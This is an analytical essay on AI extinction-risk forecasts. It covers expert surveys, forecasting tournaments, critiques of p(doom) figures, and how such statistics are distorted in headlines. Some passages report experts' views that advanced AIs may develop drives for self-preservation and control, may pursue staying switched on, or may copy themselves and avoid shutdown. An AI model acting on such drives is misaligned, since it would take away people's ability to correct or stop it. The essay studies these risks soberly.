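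Grace concedes that the broad wording is a real weakness, because nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. She chose that wording because she cares about any outcome that is effectively the end of humanity. She thinks the fraction for literal extinction may be low, since some respondents wrote about other risks when they had the chance. She also accepts that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead people, who may picture quite different causes for "extinction" and "disempowerment".

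Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the questions did not specify how extinction would happen, what the AI could do or when it could do it. Leaving out the mechanism is defensible, because a question about one mechanism would measure only part of the risk. But it means that two researchers who both answer 5% may be afraid of different things.

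A stricter definition is possible. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. They did this for a world where AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and for one where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the medians:

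| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

It would be fairly easy to tell whether such a catastrophe had happened, though people might disagree about whether AI had caused it. But the clear threshold excludes a takeover in which few people die, and includes a disaster that kills a billion people and from which civilisation recovers. The panel's figures therefore can't confirm or refute the Expert Survey's 5%, even where the numbers match.

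### The case against using any number

A single person's estimate can now make the news, as in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such numbers have no authority by themselves. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they write that people would ask for evidence if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years.

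Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that a government must justify limiting people's freedom, especially when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall much more on some people than on others. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, a forecaster's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe is a poor justification to the people who lose out, unless the forecaster can explain the number. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind if academics or companies use such forecasts for their own purposes.

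They say that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. One is to count similar cases from the past, as a car insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. For AI catastrophe, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

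Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur. Physicists can estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that this does not even address whether people would lose control of such an AI.

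That leaves personal judgement, and the estimates differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least 100 times lower. The participants' explanations were mostly speculation about scenarios, much as anyone else might offer. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's estimates.

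Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't show whose judgement to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect that forecaster's lower accuracy with a common scoring rule. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

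That goes too far, because a test could consist entirely of rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, about three should happen, with only a 5% chance of none. Almost certainly none will, so the mistake would show up. Their other point about track records is stronger. Someone good at predicting elections, or even rare accidents, may have no special skill at predicting what a superintelligent machine would do.

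Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. Many people become AI researchers because they believe that AI can change the world, so they naturally think that it might do so for the worse. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong, which makes it safer to err upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are also reasons why forecasters might guess too low, but find these less persuasive. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

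Critics argue that combining thousands of guesses does not make the result reliable, because the guesses may share a bias. Grace and colleagues reply that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other fields. Both points are right, because averaging cancels out errors that go in different directions but does not remove an error that everyone makes.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply combine researchers' estimates. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and to choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible.

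### Why guesses may be unavoidable

Grace replies that governments have to guess, because rushing a technology and regulating it are both bets on how much harm it will do. She thinks that without a trustworthy model, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She also thinks the survey disproves the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. But she doesn't regard the forecasts as highly reliable, and says they are often a better reason for urgent, more careful analysis than for acting on the exact figures.

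Dietterich also wants that kind of analysis. Other fields have better tools for it than a blank box on a form. Conservation biologists, for example, use structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting and combining specialists' judgements. According to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, researchers have applied such methods only piecemeal.

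Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the numbers for another reason in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people, and that probabilities make it easier to see where two people disagree. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance.

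These numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already makes the risk at least one in 100,000, ten times what the sceptic claims to believe. The error supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only said "negligible". But catching the error doesn't show whether the corrected number is reliable.

The 2026 panel bears on another of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises, that hardly any evidence could change a forecaster's mind about AI catastrophe. For 2050 and 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave estimates five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress. By 2030 everyone will be able to see roughly which kind of progress has occurred, so the experts have at least named observable evidence that should change their estimates, though they may be wrong about how much.

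Narayanan and Kapoor also have to explain their own confidence. Their essay says that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. When the essay appeared in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, a reader named Aryeh Englander asked whether uncertainty was also a problem for their own argument. He was happy with policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

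The most direct reason for acting on weak evidence is Price's rule that less evidence is needed to justify action as the possible loss grows. He denies that AI is unusual in lacking objective probabilities. Nobody had run large statistical trials on the space shuttle before *Challenger* exploded. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. The comparison is limited because the engineers knew which part was likely to fail and in what weather, whereas nobody knows such details about an AI that doesn't exist yet.

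Price starts from an idea similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's, that how bad a mistake would be should determine who has to prove what. Price takes an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one would be much worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price thinks AI risk is like the emergency room, so the burden of proof falls on those who would dismiss the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor reason more like the court, and put the burden on those who would impose restrictions, because restrictions take away people's freedom.

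The right comparison depends on what a government wants to do. Paying researchers to check whether a danger is real is like sending a patient for a scan, and a vague 5% is enough to justify that. Halting AI development would cost far more, and an estimate that might fall sharply if the survey used a different answer format is weak support for it. The hardest cases are expensive policies that work only if governments adopt them early, because Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that concrete evidence may arrive too late.

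## Why do experts disagree so widely?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, while LeCun puts it below 1%. A government that wants to follow expert opinion has to decide which experts to trust, and knowing why they differ would help. Some may know things that others don't. They may also picture AI differently, have different habits of thinking about the future, or stand to gain from different answers.

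### Do sceptics know less?

Severin Field, then a research fellow in Cambridge, wrote the paper partly to find out whether sceptics have met the arguments they reject. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, and 111 replied, of whom two-thirds were academics. The survey asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Some 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (In the abstract Field writes that only 21% had "heard of" it, which is a slip.)

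The people who knew these ideas least were the least worried. Another of these ideas was scalable oversight, meaning ways to keep control of AI systems as they become more capable than humans. Among respondents who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

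The 15% is about four people, because only about 25 knew scalable oversight that well. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was also small, at −0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

A stronger correlation still wouldn't show whether learning about AI safety makes people worry, because people who already worry are also more likely to read about it. Working in AI safety can also produce both the knowledge and the worry, because people in the field learn its vocabulary and have worried colleagues. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from the fellowship programme that paid for the survey.

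Field also ran an experiment, which could in principle show the direction. Respondents were given one of four short readings at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but no more than chance could explain. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each reading, so Field could have detected only a large effect. The readings also took only five minutes, so the experiment was a weak test of how knowing a field affects concern.

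### Months of argument

In a much longer test of the arguments, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar describes how 169 superforecasters and experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.38%, while a quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%. These estimates hardly changed during the tournament, although the organisers offered incentives to share good arguments.

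Karger and colleagues point out that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, since people who pool their arguments should move closer together. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when they were less likely to be embarrassed by the outcome. The strongest believers in AI risk fit this account, because their forecasts were particularly extreme for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Sceptics may well have the same habit, since nobody can check their forecasts for 2100 soon either.

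In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people who strongly disagreed. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the two groups. Nine superforecasters and two domain experts made up the sceptical one. The concerned group consisted of 11 domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as one of its main causes. Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. These are the groups' median forecasts:

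| Forecast | Sceptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

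Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives an idea of how far apart the groups still were at the end:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of seeing it if not)

The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832, and the concerned group's 20% means odds of 1 to 4. To move a sceptic from the first to the second, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Arguments that both sides have already heard are unlikely to change a sceptic's estimate that much.

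This is stronger evidence than Field's that sceptics aren't merely uninformed. The sceptics had spent two working weeks on the subject, and the institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Many participants who changed their forecasts said the discussion wasn't the reason. But the organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the same arguments might have more effect on someone undecided.

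Scholars in other fields don't often convert each other this way either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed participants on whether their collaborations had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some had learned from their joint studies when each side's theory held and when it failed. The AI forecasters could not run such a study, because no experiment today can show what a superintelligent machine would do.

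### What the two sides picture

Field found that beliefs clustered into two worldviews, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always switch off a bad system. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

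These were tendencies, and the sample didn't split into two camps. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares total 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. That is a reasonable position, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

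The adversarial collaboration found more specific disagreements. Nearly all participants expected AI to surpass human thinking in most fields this century, but the groups disagreed about how long AI would then take to far exceed human ability in everything, and how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction. They also disagreed about whether killing every living person would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. Only the disagreement about goals resembles Field's split between tools and agents.

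Timing explains much of the gap. The sceptics expected humans to remain in charge for about 400 years longer than the concerned group expected, and the two groups gave fairly close estimates of severe harm within 1,000 years. However, the 1,000-year question also covered more kinds of harm, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, so the longer period isn't the only reason the gap narrowed.

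Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about catastrophe. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics cared more about a demonstration like that than about theory, and the concerned group would be reassured by several years without one. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between typical members of the two groups. AI's near-term economic effects were an even weaker crux, so figures on layoffs probably won't settle the argument about extinction.

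### Habits of forecasting

The groups also had different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the sudden end of humanity unlikely. The concerned participants thought of the many large mammals that died out on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

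One good reason to distrust such arguments is that if a catastrophe needs five things to happen, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, its overall chance is only 33%. But a reader commenting on the institute's post noted that the concerned group had begun a summary of its own view with the claim that "non-extinction requires many things to go right". If survival needs five such things, then the 33% is the chance of survival, so the answer depends on which outcome a person treats as the default. The reader added that the group's claim was missing from the sceptics' summary of the concerned position, which suggests that the two sides understood each other a little less well than the institute thought.

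Another reader argued that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical evidence supports the opposing view. A third replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable.

Events have now tested some of these habits, and the assumption that things change slowly has failed badly for AI. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. As in Todd's comparison, both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. On average across four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcome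 a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%.

Experts and superforecasters both expected too much progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected faster change in AI than the superforecasters did, but there they were closer to the truth. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

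The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk. The experts' better record on AI progress is therefore a weak reason to adopt their view of extinction risk. But the accuracy scores also include questions about energy and weapons, which could obscure a link between accuracy about AI and concern about it.

Some of the gap has closed since then. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the institute's survey of a standing panel of experts and superforecasters from 20 April to 11 May. One question measured AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86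 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the difference between them from 0.36 to 0.17.

Watching AI improve for nine months may have narrowed disagreement more than four months of argument did in 2022. But the panel and the tournament used different questions, and AI's expected impact isn't the same as its danger.

The panel also forecast the arrival of AGI, which the institute defined strictly as an AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Quoting "AGI by 2050" without that condition overstates the forecast. The typical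 expert's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%, which makes it somewhat more likely than not that AGI will not have arrived by then.

### Does distance make people more certain?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed another reason why some people sound much surer than others. In a 1998 essay he described a "certainty trough". People who produce technical knowledge are fairly uncertain about it because they know where it is weak. People one step removed, who use or promote it, are more certain because they see the results without the difficulties. Uncertainty rises again among outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise, so a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle. If this is true of AI, executives and commentators should sound more confident than the people who build the models.

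O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL say their survey supports this idea. They write that "distance lends enchantment" in AI, and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it. That may be true, but their data don't show it, because they didn't ask respondents how certain they were. They also surveyed only researchers, so they couldn't compare those who train the most advanced models with executives, investors or commentators.

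The survey shows that researchers disagree with each other and have many different worries, but each of them could still be certain of their own view. A question on training data comes closer to measuring uncertainty. About 5% of the researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public in another survey. This difference fits the outer edge of MacKenzie's trough, but it also fits the simpler idea that people who know more about a subject have more opinions about it. Testing for the trough requires data on the people in the middle.

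Company researchers were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. It isn't clear what this means for the trough. These researchers may be the closest to the technology, since companies build the leading models, or they may have a product to defend.

### Interests and inside knowledge

The same difficulty affects the best recent data on what people inside an AI company expect. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of these staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

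The staff may know more, because their daily work gives them evidence about where AI is going that most Americans lack. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

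Anthropic's staff also have a financial interest in the answer. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now a $1 trillion public company. Anyone who owns its shares gains when investors expect rapid progress. People who already expect AI to change everything are more likely to apply for a job there.

Inside knowledge, financial interest and self-selection would each lead staff to expect more from AI than the public does. The survey can't separate these effects, because staff differ from the public in all three ways. Separating them would require comparing staff with people who differ from the public in only some of these ways, such as outside evaluators who can study the models but own no shares, or investors who own shares but never see unreleased models. Even a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 wouldn't show why staff had expected more, since people with a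 stake in a forecast can still be right.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the sample as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults and notes that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. This agreement doesn't rule out the possibility that self-interest inflated the staff's predictions. Self-interest might be expected to inflate their view of today's models too, but wishful thinking is easier when nobody can check the answer yet, and Karger and colleagues suspected the tournament's forecasters of this.

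The institute's panel allows a somewhat better test of whether interests shape forecasts. In 2026 its superforecasters gave a 34% chance of AI being a "technology of the century" by 2040, almost the same as the experts' 35%, and the two groups were also close on the levels above it. A career in AI can't be the main reason for expecting so much if people chosen for their forecasting record expect it too. Forecasts from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists also differed little in the panel's first three rounds. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But just 20 of the panel's industry members worked for leading AI companies, and the questions were mostly about progress and impact.

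In Field's survey, the widest gap in views on catastrophic risk was between safety researchers and everyone else. On a scale where 5 meant strong agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, people in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The survey included at most ten safety researchers, and people often choose that job because they are already worried. They also have a financial interest, since their funding depends on others taking the danger seriously. One reader of the institute's post thought that worried people have a non-financial interest as well, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history.

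## What happens to an estimate between the survey and the headline?

Most people never read these surveys. They see an estimate in a talk, headline or book after several people have shortened the original finding, which may have changed its meaning. In a few cases we can trace an estimate from the researchers' question to the public version and then to the correction.

### Half of AI researchers

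By the spring of 2023, a claim about AI and human extinction was spreading through conferences, podcasts and newspapers. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Time* that, according to a recent survey, half of AI researchers saw "at least a 10% chance" that AI would cause human extinction. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns against harmful technology, made the same claim in a popular talk, *The AI Dilemma*. According to Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, the talk cited the survey three times and described the respondents as "over 700 top academics and researchers".

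Mathias Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, traced the claim to the 2022 wave of the Expert Survey. The survey team contacted about 4,271 researchers, and 738 of them (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire. Of these, 149 answered the plain question about extinction or disempowerment, with a median estimate of 5%. Another 162 answered the version about human inability to control AI, with a median of 10%. Half of this second group (81 people) gave a probability of 10% or more.

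The "half of AI researchers" were 81 people. The "over 700" in the talk is the number of people who took the survey, more than four times the number who answered this question. Harris's website mentioned the inability to control AI, but Tegmark left it out, which makes his sentence sound like a result from the plain question. Fewer than half can have answered 10% or more to the plain question, because its median was 5%. Both men also left out disempowerment, so readers would have thought only of everyone dying.

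Sundin's main objection, that 162 answers from 4,271 invitations is a response rate of 4%, is mistaken. Most of the 738 participants didn't answer the question about control because they weren't asked it. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that each participant received a random selection of the questions, which let the team ask about many more things without lengthening the questionnaire. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that in the very similar 2023 survey, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

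A polling firm does much the same when it asks 1,000 voters about taxes and picks 200 of them at random for an extra question about schools. The 200 answers are less precise than 1,000 would be, but they aren't biased by people refusing to talk about schools. With 162 answers, chance alone could move a result of 50% about seven points either way from what all 738 respondents would have said. The response rate that matters for non-response bias is still 17%.

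The 2023 survey is a check on this result because about four times as many people answered the same question. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of the survey's respondents gave such odds, depending on which extinction question they saw. The highest figure almost certainly comes from the question about control. "Half" was therefore a fair summary of the answers to that question in both years, but not of the answers to the others.

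Sundin was right that campaigners had picked the version with the higher answer, and that people with papers at two machine-learning conferences can't represent all AI researchers. He also objected to people presenting the result by asking whether you would board a plane if half of its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing. He wrote that nobody has built or drawn this plane, so the question is more like asking the Wright brothers how safe a jumbo jet would be. Comparing the respondents to engineers does imply that they have a kind of knowledge they never claimed to have.

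But Sundin's title denies that half of AI researchers hold this view, and a low response rate can't show that they don't. It only means we don't know how the other 83% would have answered. Techdirt likewise called the claim false, when parts of it were false and the rest was unproven.

It's hard to see what these corrections achieved. In October 2025, more than two years after Sundin's article, Grace was still explaining that respondents hadn't skipped the extinction questions. Besides the earlier misunderstanding that 700 people had answered, there was now a second one, that hardly anyone had been willing to.

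### One set of answers, several true headlines

The report on the 2022 survey also contains a figure of 48%, which is easy to mistake for the same result. It comes from the question in which people divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, and 48% of those who answered gave at least 10% to the worst one, "extremely bad". Respondents had to assume that better-than-human machines would exist one day, so someone who doubts that could give a high number and still think the overall risk is small.

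AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* lists this result separately from the explicit extinction questions, so the team didn't cause the confusion. Sundin counted 559 answers to the question about five outcomes. Every headline in this table is invented, but each would be true of the people who gave those answers:

| Possible headline | Figure behind it |
|---|---|
| Typical AI researcher sees 5% chance of disaster | The median for "extremely bad" |
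| AI researchers put chance of disaster at 14% | The mean |
| Nearly half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster | 48% answered 10% or more |
| One AI researcher in four sees no chance of disaster | 25% answered 0% |
| One in 11 thinks disaster at least as likely as not | 9% answered 50% or more |
| Twice as many expect a wonderful outcome as a terrible one | 20% gave "extremely good" at least 50%, against 9% for "extremely bad" |

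The top line and the third line describe the same survey, but a reader who saw them in different newspapers might think that two surveys had disagreed. If just 12 of the 559 people surveyed had raised their answers from 5% to 10%, more than half would have been at 10% or above, and the median would have doubled. The median is unstable here because only 27% of people gave an answer between zero and 10%. A quarter said zero, and almost half said 10% or more.

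The last line resembles Sundin's summary that twice as many respondents "believed in a good outcome than a bad one". He is comparing 110 people with 50, who together make up less than a third of those who answered. His summary leaves out the rest, who gave neither extreme a chance of 50% or more.

Even the trend depends on which figures are compared. The share of researchers giving "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, while the medians stayed the same. The team also invited researchers from more conferences in 2023, so the fall may reflect a different mix of people. Someone who wanted to report that researchers were becoming less worried could still have cited the fall accurately, and someone who wanted to report the opposite could have cited AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, which points out that the share giving the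 worst outcome at least a 50% chance tripled from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022.

### Only 3% of AI researchers

The other widely repeated figure comes from the University College London (UCL) survey, in which 3.4% of answers to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned existential risk. The paper's abstract states that only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks, which fairly reflects the question. The title of the team's RAI UK summary replaces "prioritise" with "concerned". That wording can easily become "only 3% of AI researchers worry about existential risk", which leaves out that the survey asked for each researcher's greatest worry.

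The coding also makes the number look smaller, because the team counted alignment and control, disempowerment, advanced AI and safety separately. Adding them together would bring the share to at most 12%.

The survey shows how much the missing "most" matters. O’Donovan and colleagues also gave respondents a list of possible harms from which they could choose several, and the use of people's data without consent was among the three chosen most often. In the open question, only 4.0% of answers were about privacy and 1.1% about training data. A journalist who left out "most" when reporting those figures could write that hardly any AI researchers worry about data being used without consent. There's no comparable check for extinction, but the example shows that many researchers can worry about a harm even when few name it as their biggest worry.

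People who rejected the "half" claim because of its 4% response rate ought to be at least as sceptical of the 3% figure. Only 3.7% of the people the UCL team emailed answered the open question. Here the low rate does reflect non-response, because the team did not limit the question to a random subset. Grace also objects in her FAQ that the team apparently left out a fifth of the completed surveys. The March 2026 version of the paper mentions her post in a footnote as an "interesting response", but its abstract gives the 3% without the response rate.

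### A vote share reported as a probability

Sometimes an estimate's meaning changes before any journalist reports it. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its standing panel of 339 experts. The panellists had read scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world "most closely mirroring" this scenario. The institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, shortened that to a 23% chance of rapid progress.

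A critic on the forum explained in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* that the institute had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress that had occurred. The 23% was therefore a forecast of a share of the vote. The critic compared it with predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the votes in an election, which is very different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

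Consider three experts who all answer 23%:

- Anna is certain that progress will be moderate, but she expects 23% of the panel to be enthusiasts who will call it rapid whatever happens. She sees no chance that "rapid" wins the vote.
- Ben thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and otherwise nobody will. He gives "rapid" a 23% chance of winning.
- Carla thinks it equally likely that nobody will choose "rapid" or that 46% will, with the rest of the panel split evenly between slow and moderate. Her average is 23% too, but she gives "rapid" a 50% chance of winning.

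The survey can't distinguish between them. Their shared answer is the chance that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid", which isn't what readers of the report wanted to know.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, showed that the report had mixed up three questions. The survey asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid" to describe progress. A footnote in the report described this as the chance that panellists would choose "rapid", and readers would think the experts had given the chance of rapid progress itself. In the discussion under the post, one of the report's authors replied that nobody will be able to measure in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can count votes and so reward the people who predicted them best. The author also maintained that the results could still stand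 as probabilities, as long as the report said "best matching".

The critic raised the problem on 20 November. By 2 December the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) used the new wording on his blog in December, but copies with the old wording still circulate.

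Only one of the 18 questions was affected, as titotal noted. The correction also did not address another of titotal's complaints, that the panel could not choose a future slower than the slow scenario, even though that scenario included AI that could do half of all freelance programming jobs of about eight hours. The report's author replied that some panellists had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

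### Water in Chile and ransomware at MIT

Figures on AI's present harms go wrong in similar ways. In *Empire of AI*, a bestselling book about OpenAI and its industry, the journalist Karen Hao described a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, near Santiago, Chile. She wrote that it could use "more than one thousand times" as much water in a year as all of the town's roughly 88,000 residents.

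Her endnote gave the calculation. Google had told the Chilean government that the data centre could use 169 litres a second, which is 5,329,584,000 litres a year. The town had used 5,097,946 litres in 2019, and dividing the data centre's annual figure by the town's gives 1,045.

Andy Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, noticed that this would leave each resident with less than a fifth of a litre a day for everything, including drinking. He suspected that someone had mistaken cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each, for litres. Hao (2025) found that the government document she had relied on gave its figures in cubic metres but labelled them as litres. With the right units the ratio is 1.045, and the sentence now reads that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". She took responsibility for not having checked whether the number made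 sense.

Masley had also found a mistake in Hao's claim that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study she cited gave that range, equal to 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres, for water *withdrawal*, which is all the water that data centres and the power plants supplying them take from rivers and other sources. Power plants return most of it. The study put *consumption*, the water that evaporates, at 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about a tenth as much. Hao changed "consume" to "use" and explained that the total includes the water needed to generate electricity.

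Masley and Hao still disagree about Cerrillos. Masley calculates that the original claim was 4,500 times too high. A factor of 1,000 is a plain error, but the rest is an estimate based largely on one other site. Masley argues that 169 litres a second is the most Google could draw, and that a Google data centre in Oregon with a similar permit uses about a fifth of its limit. Hao replies that there is no agreed way to discount the limit for a data centre that hasn't been built, and that companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain.

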